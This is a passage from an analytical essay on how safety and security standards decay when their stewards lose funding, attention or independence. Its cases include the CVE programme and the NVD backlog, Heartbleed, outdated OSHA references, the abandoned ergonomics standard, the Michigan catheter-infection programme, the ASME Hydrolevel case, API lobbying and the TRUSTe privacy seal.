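The European database was never a full replacement because it relies on CVE identifiers, as an ENISA official told an audience in August 2026. It would have been disrupted too if MITRE had stopped. The Foundation had no clear right to take over. MITRE holds the CVE trademark, and when Open Source Security asked a Foundation board member whether CISA, MITRE or the programme had endorsed the Foundation, the member wouldn't answer.

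Unlike a plug standard, a numbering system needs someone to stop two groups from giving the same flaw different numbers. If CVE had closed, each company would have wanted to join the system the others chose, but would have had no obvious way to know which one. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of this kind of fragmentation and proposed a successor funded by several governments, philanthropies and industry.

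Some of that money may have been available already. Kent Landfield, an officer of the CVE Foundation, told Inside Cybersecurity that other organisations had asked how they could help pay while one organisation still funded everything. The Foundation also said it had received hundreds of emails, some offering financial support. These offers suggest that the programme depended on one sponsor partly because of how CISA and MITRE had set it up, and only partly because of free-riding. However, offering money in the week of a crisis is much easier than paying every year.

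#### Funding and data quality in 2026

For most of the following year, CVE's board knew little about the programme's finances. In May 2025, the board asked its members to compile funding questions for the sponsor (CVE Board, 2025). The minutes for 21 January 2026 record a reply to public worries about March, saying that "there is no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond that month (CVE Board, 2026). At the same meeting, a member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the board's secretariat again said it couldn't share the document.

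In March, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE had moved from competing for leftover funds to having a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, called this "a huge change," and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans. Another source called the deal "a mystery contract with a mystery number." Nobody outside CISA and MITRE seems able to check how much money there is or how long it will last.

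The protected line is probably an improvement, but it doesn't make the programme independent. Tod Beardsley, another board member, wrote for the security company runZero (2026) that CISA still pays year to year. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can prioritise a programme and still depend on Congress for its annual budget. A proposal to write CVE into federal law would have let the programme's funds carry over between years and let CISA accept foreign contributions, but it didn't reach a vote in the House of Representatives that summer. CISA was still the only federal sponsor in August.

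By late 2026, the main worry had moved from the programme's survival to its quality. CVE had published more than 67,000 identifiers by mid-September, and forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). The total passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). AI tools are finding flaws much faster than people did.

In September, CISA published a plan for better records. Critics quoted by Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, liked the aims but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said it ignored the most important problem, the large and growing share of new records that lack a machine-readable identifier. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, said CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but didn't publish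 them. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the programme, was leaving.

A shortage of money may not be the main reason improvements were neglected, though a steward with a limited budget would be expected to put keeping the service running first. Beardsley complains that the board has no real authority to make MITRE update its website or to demand better data. Without that authority, quality could decline for years even if the budget were generous.

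### The National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record often lacks information that defenders need to act. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has long supplied it. Its analysts read each new record and add a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of programming error, and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security scanners compare that list with the programs installed on a company's machines.

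In February 2024 this analysis slowed almost to a halt. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in the support it received from other agencies. In a study published that May, VulnCheck found that analysts had not processed about 93 per cent of the roughly 12,700 flaws added since 12 February. The unprocessed flaws included about half of the new ones that attackers were known to be using. VulnCheck sells a competing service, but anyone could check its count against the public database.

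NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. It missed that target, though by November it had processed the backlogged flaws that CISA listed as under active attack. By March 2025 its analysts were working as fast as they had before the slowdown, but the backlog kept growing because submissions had risen by 32 per cent in 2024. In April 2025 NIST stopped routine work on flaws published before 2018.

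A steward can run short of money without anyone cutting its budget. Starks notes that submissions to the database rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. If the budget had stayed the same, the money available for each submission would have fallen by more than 70 per cent.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws on CISA's list and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 presidential order defined as critical. Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST doesn't routinely analyse them. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but at that rate they could handle only about two in five of the CVEs published by mid-November 2026.

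It is sensible for analysts who can't read everything to start with the flaws that attackers are using. But this may leave nobody analysing the flaws that matter to a small company with unusual software. If the company's scanner depends on the missing product list, it may report nothing, just as it would if the software had no known flaws.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number, often the software's maker, had already supplied one. This saves analysts' time but removes a second opinion on how serious a company's own mistakes are.

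This case fits the predicted order well. The website stayed up and new entries kept appearing, while NIST cut the skilled work it had done on each one. It is harder to say how much protection users lost, because CISA runs a similar service called Vulnrichment, and many security companies and large firms do their own assessments. Users who can pay for a commercial service have probably lost little.

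The NVD's slow decline also drew less attention than the CVE scare. In April 2025, the technology news site The Stack called the NVD "arguably in even worse a crisis" than CVE, but the NVD had no expiry date to alarm people. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Comments were due by 13 October, more than two and a half years after the slowdown began.

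### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

Unlike CVE and the NVD, OpenSSL had hardly any budget to lose. It is a free software library that implements Transport Layer Security (TLS), the published standard that browsers and websites follow to connect securely. The Internet Engineering Task Force maintains the standard. Most programmers don't write their own code for TLS, and in 2014 a large share of the world's web servers relied on OpenSSL.

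Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled OpenSSL's money, described its finances in a blog post, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014). Donations came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation also earned money from support contracts and consulting but had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

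The Heartbleed flaw became public on 7 April 2014. A 2012 addition to the standard let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to confirm that the connection was still working. The message included its own length, which OpenSSL failed to check. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites offering secure connections were vulnerable at first.

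The fault was in the code, not the standard, which required programmers to discard any message whose stated length was too large. One of the standard's authors also wrote the faulty code, so ignorance of the rule can't have been the cause. A reviewer missed the mistake, and the code went out to users in March 2012. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the mistake two years later.

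TLS is a compatibility standard, and website owners had a strong incentive to follow it because browsers couldn't connect securely otherwise. But that incentive covers only the parts of the standard that make a connection work, and a server that leaks its memory connects just as well as one that doesn't. The instruction to discard false messages was a safety rule within that standard, and somebody had to do the tedious work of checking that the code implemented it.

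Small donors sent about $9,000 within days of the disaster. Later that month the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $3.9 million. In May the initiative agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. Its annual budget was 650 times what OpenSSL had been getting in donations, but it also had other projects to support.

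These companies had used OpenSSL for years, and $100,000 was a trivial sum to them. Greater awareness of the benefit and some public embarrassment probably moved them more than any change in the benefit itself. They also paid jointly, which made it harder for one to leave the bill to the others.

A few more salaries would have made it more likely that somebody noticed the missing check that caused Heartbleed, but they would not have guaranteed it, because well-funded teams make similar mistakes. In February 2014, Apple, which could have afforded as many reviewers as it wanted, had to fix a repeated line of code that made its own TLS software skip an important security check.

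OpenSSL also complicates the predicted order of cuts. Its foundation didn't drop routine checking after a loss of income, because it had never had much income for that purpose. Customers paid for support and for work they needed themselves, and nobody was buying a careful second look at code that seemed to work. (An open-source project can also lose its maintainers, with or without money.)

### What happens to health programmes

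Researchers have followed far more health programmes than safety standards after their initial funding ended. Typically, a clinic or school receives a grant to start a service and must later decide whether to keep it going.

Scheirer (2005, *Is Sustainability Possible?*) reviewed 19 studies of such programmes in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies that reported figures, at least 60 per cent of sites were still running at least one part of the programme. Programmes were more likely to last when staff could adapt them, when they suited the host organisation's mission, and when somebody inside it championed them. It also helped if staff or clients could see the benefits and if other organisations supported the programme.

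Later reviews are less encouraging about whole programmes. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2012) reviewed 125 studies in *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* and found that programmes continued in part more often than in full. Herlitz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 18 programmes in *The sustainability of public health interventions in schools*. None survived in full, though all but one continued in part at some schools.

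By Scheirer's measure, a steward that closed its laboratory, dismissed its inspectors and kept only its website would count as continuing, so the 60 per cent figure is not the chance that a safety standard will survive. Much of the evidence also comes from staff describing their own programmes, and they have some reason to say the work goes on.

A clinic also has an incentive to keep a useful service because its own patients benefit, and it can often give the work to staff it already employs. A steward's work mostly benefits people outside its organisation, and the steward may have no host to take over the salaries. Stewards therefore probably do worse than health programmes after losing their first funder, at least in the costly work of checking and analysis.

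## When attention moves on and a standard stops being updated

A steward can have enough money and still let a standard go out of date. The volunteers who would revise it may have changed jobs, or the accident that brought them together may have happened ten years ago. Firms can then follow the text exactly while it covers less and less of the danger. This is drift, in which a standard loses its effect because its text isn't updated as the world changes.

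A standard usually starts to fall out of date when a new product or way of working brings a hazard it doesn't address. Somebody may propose a revision, but the committee has stopped meeting or can't agree. Buyers, insurers and inspectors keep citing the standard because it is already in their contracts and checklists. A firm that passes the old test can truthfully advertise that it meets the standard, so it has little reason to do more.

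Suppose workshop machines would injure 100 people a year without a safety standard, and the standard prevents 80 of those injuries. Then a new type of machine arrives that injures another 100 people a year in ways the standard doesn't cover. The standard still prevents 80 injuries a year, but 120 people are now injured instead of 20. It prevents only 40 per cent of the injuries that would otherwise occur, down from 80 per cent, even though every firm still complies. Someone who studied only the old type of machine would not see this decline.

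The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea of drift to explain changes in American social policy. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) defined drift as a change in a policy's operation or effect without a significant change in its structure. Most American social programmes had kept their formal rules since the 1970s, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Fewer low-paid workers had health insurance through their employers, for example, and no public programme had expanded to make up for it.

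Hacker argued that drift is often deliberate, though he accepted that some is inadvertent. Opponents of a popular programme may lack the votes to repeal it, but they can get much of what they want by blocking updates. His example was the defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s. Research that counted only formal policy changes would have treated that defeat as a non-event, although it left many people without cover.

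Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that an institution stays the same only if its supporters keep adjusting it as conditions change. Hacker contributed a chapter on drift to the book. *Layering and Drift* (2005), a post about the chapter on the academic blog Crooked Timber, drew the further implication that programmes that work indirectly, for instance through tax incentives to employers, are more vulnerable to drift than programmes the government runs itself.

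Voluntary safety standards are among the most indirect forms of public protection, since a private committee writes them and firms carry them out. Committees work by consensus and allow appeals, which gives opponents of an update several chances to block it. Drift is probably easier in safety standards than in social programmes, because pensioners notice when their pension buys less, whereas few workers know which edition of a standard their machines meet.

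### The five-year rule

ANSI tries to prevent drift with a schedule. The steward of an American National Standard must review it at least every five years, and can then revise it, reaffirm it (keep it unchanged for another term) or withdraw it. The steward can ask for more time, but ANSI withdraws any standard that nobody has revised or reaffirmed within ten years of its approval. ASTM's five-year ballots follow the same pattern. ANSI (2026) told the bodies it accredits that its procedural rules were unchanged for 2026 and asked them to return their annual compliance forms.

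Reaffirmation is the weak point of a rule that requires a decision on a standard every five years, because a committee can reaffirm a standard without changing a word. A notice in ANSI's bulletin of proposed standards concerns a standard on equipment for consolidating spent fuel rods from nuclear reactors. The standard's last revision was 25 years old, and some of the other standards it cited no longer existed, but the committee had kept it valid by reaffirming it, most recently until January 2026. The approaching deadline does seem to have prompted a proposal to revise the text.

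Age alone doesn't prove drift. A committee that reaffirms a standard for a mature product may have checked it carefully and found nothing to change. But an outsider can't easily distinguish a careful review from a vote by members who wanted to get through the agenda.

Reviews also cost the steward money, which it often recovers by selling the standard. *To Fee or Not to Fee, That Is the Question*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine EHS Today, reported that the American Society of Safety Engineers was then running nine committees responsible for more than 100 standards. The International Safety Equipment Association, a trade association, expected that losing sales revenue would hurt its finances but said it would keep writing standards because its members' industries needed them. Unlike a general safety charity, a steward whose members sell safety equipment has a commercial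 reason to keep revising its standards.

If no committee maintains a standard, it eventually loses its status as an American National Standard. ANSI does not write new editions itself. Any law that cites the old text stays in force until a legislature or agency changes the law.

### The 1970 grinding-wheel standard

A grinding wheel spins fast enough to throw pieces across a workshop if it breaks. The ANSI B7.1 standard addresses this danger and covers, among other things, the wheel's guard and the flanges, or plates, that clamp the wheel to the machine. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, needed rules quickly in the early 1970s and took many from private standards. One of its rules requires guards on grinding machines to meet the 1970 edition of B7.1.

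EHS Today's *Safeguarding* (2004) lists later editions of the abrasive wheel standard from 1978, 1988 and 2000, and the University of Illinois library record for *Safety Requirements for the Use, Care & Protection of Abrasive Wheels* lists another from 2017. None of them replaced the 1970 edition in OSHA's rule. Federal agencies can incorporate only the particular edition they cite, because otherwise a private committee could change the law by voting to revise its standard. OSHA therefore has to amend its rule each time it adopts a newer edition.

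eCFR's *Abrasive wheel machinery*, the government's online text of the rule, still cited the 1970 edition of the standard in August 2026, even though the private committee had kept the standard up to date.

A firm that follows the newest edition of a standard can technically break the law if the regulation still relies on an older one. In 1991 the toolmaker Makita asked OSHA about the flanges on a four-inch grinding wheel of a kind common on hand-held grinders. The 1988 ANSI edition set separate requirements for small wheels based on the size of the center hole, and OSHA (1992) acknowledged that it was more detailed than the 1970 edition. "Although ANSI has updated its standard since the 1970 edition, OSHA has not," the agency wrote.

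OSHA answered that it would not cite an employer who fully followed the 1988 requirements on mounting the wheel. Its policy on *de minimis* violations, which have no direct or immediate bearing on safety or health, lets an employer follow a current private standard instead of OSHA's older rule if workers are at least as well protected. OSHA then issues no citation or penalty and doesn't require the employer to change anything.

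This policy sensibly avoids penalizing firms that follow the newer edition, but it adds no penalty for ignoring it. An employer whose guards meet the 1970 edition still complies with OSHA's rule on guard design, however much the committee has learned since.

Firms may have other reasons to keep up with new editions of a standard. *Safeguarding* points out that an injured worker's lawyer can use a private standard in court to show how the employer should have guarded a machine, and that buyers often require equipment to meet a particular standard. A manufacturer that wants to sell to cautious customers will probably build to the latest edition even if OSHA's rule cites an older one. The old reference matters more for employers who keep old machines and rarely think about lawsuits.

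How much protection workers have lost is unclear. *Setting Standards*, a history of B7.1 by the grinding-wheel maker Norton Abrasives, describes a standard that changed with the technology but kept its core requirements, such as guards and flanges. If that is right, a machine that meets the 1970 edition still has most of the protection that matters. A standard for a faster-changing technology would probably lose much more of its protective value in 56 years.

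#### How common old references are

The grinding-wheel rule is one of many based on old standards. J. J. Keller's *Abrasive wheels and tools* (2022) shows that OSHA's construction rules cite the same 1970 edition. California, Oregon and South Carolina adopted similar rules. OSHA (1990) told an engineer that its rule on belts, pulleys and other moving machine parts, taken from a 1953 standard, would remain in effect until the agency revised it.

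Forklifts are a more striking case. OSHA requires new trucks to meet the design rules in a 1969 standard. The private committee has since revised that standard twelve times, most recently in 2020, according to IGARR's *Powered Industrial Trucks Design Standard Update* (2022), a reprint of an OSHA notice. That is about one new edition every four years, which suggests the committee was paying attention. OSHA (2022) proposed to adopt the latest editions. J. J. Keller's *OSHA Construction Agency Rule List* (2026), a list of planned regulations dated August 2026, showed the change still awaiting a final rule more than four years after the proposal.

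OSHA has tried to clear the backlog. In November 2004 it announced a general project to update rules based on private standards (OSHA, 2005). It first tried to delete some obsolete references through a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, but had to withdraw the fast-track rule after receiving a comment it classed as significant and adverse, according to ISHN's *OSHA withdraws consensus standards rule*. It finished the deletions through a slower procedure in September 2005. EHS Today's *OSHA to Update Agency Standards Based on Consensus Standards* reports that they affected rules on labour camps, portable power tools, sawmills, flammable liquids and welding.

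Deleting a reference to an old standard spares employers some confusion but doesn't bring in the newer requirements. OSHA has also brought in newer requirements in some areas. A list of its past rules includes a March 2016 update for eye and face protection, which came more than eleven years after the project began. *Safeguarding*, written a month into the project, had suggested that OSHA might need a year or more to recognise a new edition of a standard. For grinding wheels, OSHA quickly stopped penalising firms that used a newer edition, but it didn't change the rule.

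A legal citation can therefore preserve a standard's text and keep people complying with it after the institution that maintained it is gone. But it also fixes the minimum legal protection at the level of whichever edition the agency cited.

### The ergonomics standard nobody took over

By the 1990s, many workplace injuries were musculoskeletal disorders, meaning damage to muscles, tendons and nerves, caused by repeated movements, awkward postures and heavy lifting. Machine guards don't prevent these injuries. A committee known as Z365 spent 13 years writing a voluntary standard to manage them. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American nonprofit that promotes safety at work and on the roads, was the committee's steward, which ANSI calls a "secretariat".

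The committee finished a proposed final draft, but the National Coalition on Ergonomics, which represented employers, and 18 other industry organisations appealed. They argued that the committee was unrepresentative and that the Council had broken ANSI's procedures. ANSI's appeals panel ruled in their favour in October 2003, and on 29 October the Council gave up its role (EHS Today, *NSC Abandons Voluntary Ergonomics Standard*, 2003).

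The Council gave cost as its reason. It had already spent $531,000 on the standard, and the ruling would have added administrative work. Its president, Alan McMillan, told the magazine that lawsuits and appeals had made the secretariat's job more expensive, and that posting standards on the internet had made it harder to recover the money through sales. He also complained that the Council had "taken a lot of heat from both sides" without any say in the standard's content.

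Union members of the committee thought the Council had lost interest. In EHS Today's *Is the NSC Stepping Back from Workplace Safety?* (2003), Bill Kojola of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said the Council had ignored its responsibility and announced its decision at the last minute on a conference call. Dave LeGrende of the Communications Workers of America saw a longer trend. He had heard that the Council wanted to focus on subjects such as road safety, where it could avoid dealing with unions and work more closely with companies, "because that's where the money is." McMillan said it was "absolutely untrue" that the Council was retreating from workplace safety.

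McMillan's own letter gives the unions' account some support. The Council's board had told its managers to find a way out of the role in February 2002, about 20 months before the ruling, so the extra work can't have been the Council's original reason for wanting to leave, although it may well have determined when it left. But the board's instruction doesn't prove LeGrende's explanation. The Council could have tired of an expensive fight in which both sides were angry with it, without having decided to please its corporate members.

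The sum was modest, an average of about $41,000 a year over 13 years, but the Council could expect little in return. It sold no product that depended on the standard, and some of the companies it worked with opposed the project.

ANSI had no duty to look for a successor. Anne Caldas, who ran its procedures for standards, explained that another organisation could apply for accreditation if it wanted the job, and "absent that we have no standard." McMillan said the Council had looked for a replacement but wasn't sure who would take over. Nobody did, and the draft never became an American National Standard.

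The episode resembles the blocking that Hacker describes. Opponents could block the standard without persuading the committee that its draft was wrong. They only had to make the steward's job more burdensome than the steward would accept, and then nobody else wanted it. The industry groups did have a procedural case, since the appeals panel sided with them, and a committee that leaves out important interests shouldn't be able to call its text a consensus. But workers with injured wrists went without the standard whether the appeal was justified or obstructive.

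They had few alternatives, because Congress had rescinded OSHA's mandatory ergonomics rule two years earlier and Washington State had just repealed its own. Employers could still use the Council's draft as advice, but customers and certifiers had no recognised standard they could ask employers to meet.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

Some safety practices last after the initial attention fades. The best-known example comes from intensive care units in Michigan, where doctors and nurses tried to prevent infections from catheters, thin tubes placed in a patient's large veins. They followed five recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency: washing their hands, wearing full protective clothing and covering the patient, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding veins in the groin where possible, and removing catheters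 that a patient no longer needed.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the state hospital association ran the programme, the Keystone ICU project, with federal money. Each unit formed a team with a senior executive, a doctor and nurses, and received regular figures on its own infections. The original study, *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, found a reduction of up to 66 per cent over 18 months.

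The federal money then ended. Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues followed the units for another 18 months in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2010). The rates below are infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The last column adjusts for differences between hospitals.

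| Time after the programme started in a unit | Units reporting | Mean rate | Median rate | Adjusted rate relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 55 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 0–3 months | 95 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 16–18 months | 95 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 34–36 months | 85 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.34 |

The fall in the mean exaggerates the improvement, because a few units had extremely high rates at the beginning. The adjusted figures show a reduction of about two-thirds that lasted. During the second 18 months the rate changed by about 1 per cent a quarter, which was not statistically significant. Results were similar in the 43 units that reported continuously throughout, so missing reports probably don't explain the finding.

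Later figures are also good. According to an abstract reproduced by IVTEAM, a website about intravenous treatment, the mean rate across 121 units in 73 hospitals fell from 2.5 in 2004 to 0.76 in 2013. Few voluntary standards have a record of protection that long and that well measured.

Much of the steward's work continued, so we can't conclude that hospitals had formed a habit and no longer needed a steward. Hospital infection staff kept counting infections every month, and the teams kept reporting the figures to senior managers and training new employees. The hospital association still held meetings, but about other safety projects. An insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, paid hospitals at first for submitting their data and later according to the statewide infection rate.

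Pronovost and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of these activities. They had no money to check formally whether each unit was keeping up its team, staff training, monthly counts and reports to managers, so they relied on informal reports from nearly all units that this work was continuing. The study therefore measured protection much better than it measured compliance. *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017), a summary of the ten-year analysis on PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, reports that the researchers credited thorough training and continuing support, which doesn't support doing without a steward.

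The 13 units that left could have provided the most useful evidence, but they stopped contributing data, so the follow-up covers only the 90 that stayed. After the federal money ended, the hospital association charged a fee for taking part in its new projects, and the 13 units declined to pay. Their infection rates had been similar to those of the other units before they left. If the rates had stayed low afterwards, that would have been evidence that the habit could survive without outside help.

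The Michigan study had no comparison group, which leaves open whether the programme caused the original improvement. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of a later patient-safety programme, reviews the evidence and concludes that the effect was probably real. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend. Another analysis compared 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others nearby and found a fall in deaths in hospital, but no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. Neither comparison tests what happens when support stops.

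Hospitals also had more reason to keep following their standard than most firms have to keep following a costly one. Washing hands and cleaning skin are cheap, while each infection cost about $45,000 at the time of the study and harmed a patient the staff knew. In the compliance condition, c was low and b was high, so a hospital might have continued with very little checking.

Even so, success isn't automatic. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* followed a single unit that had four infections in 2009 and none in 2011, the first year after it introduced a training programme. It then had one in each of the next three years. The study describes this as a failure to sustain the reduction, but with so few infections, their return could easily have been chance, and the rate was still well below its 2009 level.

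## When the steward loses its independence

A steward with enough money and an up-to-date standard can still make decisions that suit somebody other than the people who rely on it. The steward can weaken protection without changing the standard's wording if it makes bad decisions about what an unclear paragraph means, which firms pass or which results to publish.

The firms that a steward judges may put pressure on it. Capture occurs when those firms control its decisions. The steward's need for revenue can also put it under pressure, even if no firm gives it an instruction, because clients can take their fees elsewhere. A government office usually depends less on the firms it tests, but its political superiors can replace its director or hold back its reports.

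The cases below became public through a lawsuit, an inquiry after a disaster, a regulator's investigation and leaks to reporters. They don't include stewards whose loss of independence never became public, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### The boiler code

A heating boiler can explode if it keeps burning fuel after its water has run low. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society, therefore requires every heating boiler to have an automatic fuel cutoff. The cutoff must stop the fuel when the water falls to the lowest level visible in the gauge glass, the tube that shows how full the boiler is. By the early 1980s, 46 American states and all but one Canadian province had adopted the code, so a manufacturer whose cutoff didn't meet it had little hope of selling many.

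The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how one manufacturer used this code against another. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for fuel cutoffs for decades. In the mid-1960s a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff with a short time delay. The water level in a boiler often dips briefly as the water surges and bubbles, even when plenty is left, and the delay kept the boiler from shutting down at each dip. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel.

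John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped write. He called his answer "unofficial" so that he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery.

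Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that this doesn't follow from the code, which concerns the water level when the fuel stops. If the water can fall by at most one centimetre during the delay, a probe mounted two centimetres above the lowest visible level will always stop the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen had told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

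Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and complained. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated itself and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It did not discover that James had helped draft the original question, which came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

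The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved what its officials did. The majority answered that such a rule would encourage a standards body to know as little as possible about its own committees. It also cited a 1973 memo in which a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on. The executive praised James's skill in getting code committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products," called this "a planned strategy," and credited it with helping to win more than 70 per cent of the market.

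Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the penalty could ruin a useful organisation. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had led to a judgment of $7.5 million, though an appeals court had ordered the amount recalculated. The two companies whose executives had arranged the letter had together settled for $800,000. Powell feared that ASME might stop answering questions. ASME had already responded to the affair by publishing its answers, which let outsiders check them and led it to correct a few technical errors.

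Hardin's letter may not have made anyone less safe. His interpretation made the code stricter, and boilers still had to have a cutoff. The immediate harm was to Hydrolevel and to customers who might have preferred its device. But McDonnell & Miller needed only two well-placed volunteers and one letter to use a safety code to keep out a rival, and a firm that can do that can also keep out a safer product.

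### The oil industry's lobby

Hardin and James had to hide what they were doing, but the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, has openly combined lobbying with writing safety standards. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a vast oil spill. *Deep Water* (2011) is the report of the presidential commission that investigated, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. It states that API's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its ability to be "a reliable standard-setter for drilling safety", as quoted by ThinkProgress, a left-leaning news site.

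*The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (Facing South, 2011) reported that API had a "dominant role" in developing the industry's safety standards and had spent more than $4.8 million on lobbying the federal government. Regulators often incorporate API's standards by reference, so an expensive requirement added to a voluntary standard may later become compulsory. An association that campaigns against expensive rules therefore has a reason to leave such requirements out. It can do so without breaking any procedure, and the public sees only the published standard, not the stricter version the committee might have written.

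API rejected the criticism. Its director for exploration and production, Erik Milito, said the commission had done "a great disservice" to the industry's workers by judging the whole industry on "a single incident" (Van Ryan, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, API, 2011). He said the industry had taken many steps to improve safety before and after the accident. API had also developed more than 235 standards for exploration and production, and government regulations cited 80 of them. It was also developing a safety programme for deepwater drilling, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

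Milito had a point, since one accident is weak evidence about a whole industry's safety record. But API would have a conflict of interest even without the accident, and the number of its standards is a poor measure of how strict they are. The 80 citations make the conflict more serious, because they mean that a lobbying organisation wrote part of the law. The commission's case also has a gap, because it based its judgement on meetings and discussions with leading figures in the industry. Their testimony is useful but doesn't show how much stricter an independent body's standards would have been.

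Oil companies also employ many of the people who understand deepwater drilling, so a committee without them might write worse standards. And API welcomed the commission's call for more money for the federal agency that inspects offshore rigs, so it didn't oppose all outside control. Later in January 2011, the campaign group Oil Change International reported that, despite the criticism, the industry was going ahead with plans to give API an important safety role.

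### TRUSTe's privacy seal

A steward that depends on fees from the firms it certifies can also become lenient, even if no firm sits on its committees. TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to assure visitors that they handled personal data properly. In this privacy case, victims got junk mail and unwanted software, and some lost control of their personal details, but nobody was physically hurt. The case is useful because there are figures for both certified and uncertified firms, which are rare for safety seals.

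According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), reputable companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to the regulation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was threatening. Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for certification, and it earned nothing from sites it turned away.

Suppose a certifier has 1,000 clients who each pay $5,000 a year, for a total of $5 million. Proper annual checks would cost $500,000 and lead it to drop 50 clients, whose fees come to another $250,000. The certifier would be $750,000 worse off that year. Strictness would improve its reputation, but that may take years to bring in money, if it ever does.

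Judging by its record, TRUSTe seems to have made this calculation. Edelman found that it had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy had promised not to.

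#### Adverse selection

Adverse selection happens when people know more about their own quality or risk than the other side does, and an offer mostly attracts the people the other side least wants. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good drivers to buy generous car insurance. Similarly, a dishonest website operator may want a seal more than an honest one does, because the dishonest operator has more trouble winning trust in other ways.

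Suppose there are 900 honest websites and 100 dishonest ones, and the certifier hardly checks them. A third of the honest sites buy the seal, which is 300 sites, and so do 60 of the dishonest ones. One in six certified sites is then dishonest, compared with one in 16 uncertified sites. A visitor who trusts the seal would do better to avoid it. In general, a seal is a good sign only if

P(seal | honest) > P(seal | dishonest)

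which means that an honest site must be more likely to have the seal than a dishonest one. In the example these chances are 0.33 and 0.60, so the condition fails.

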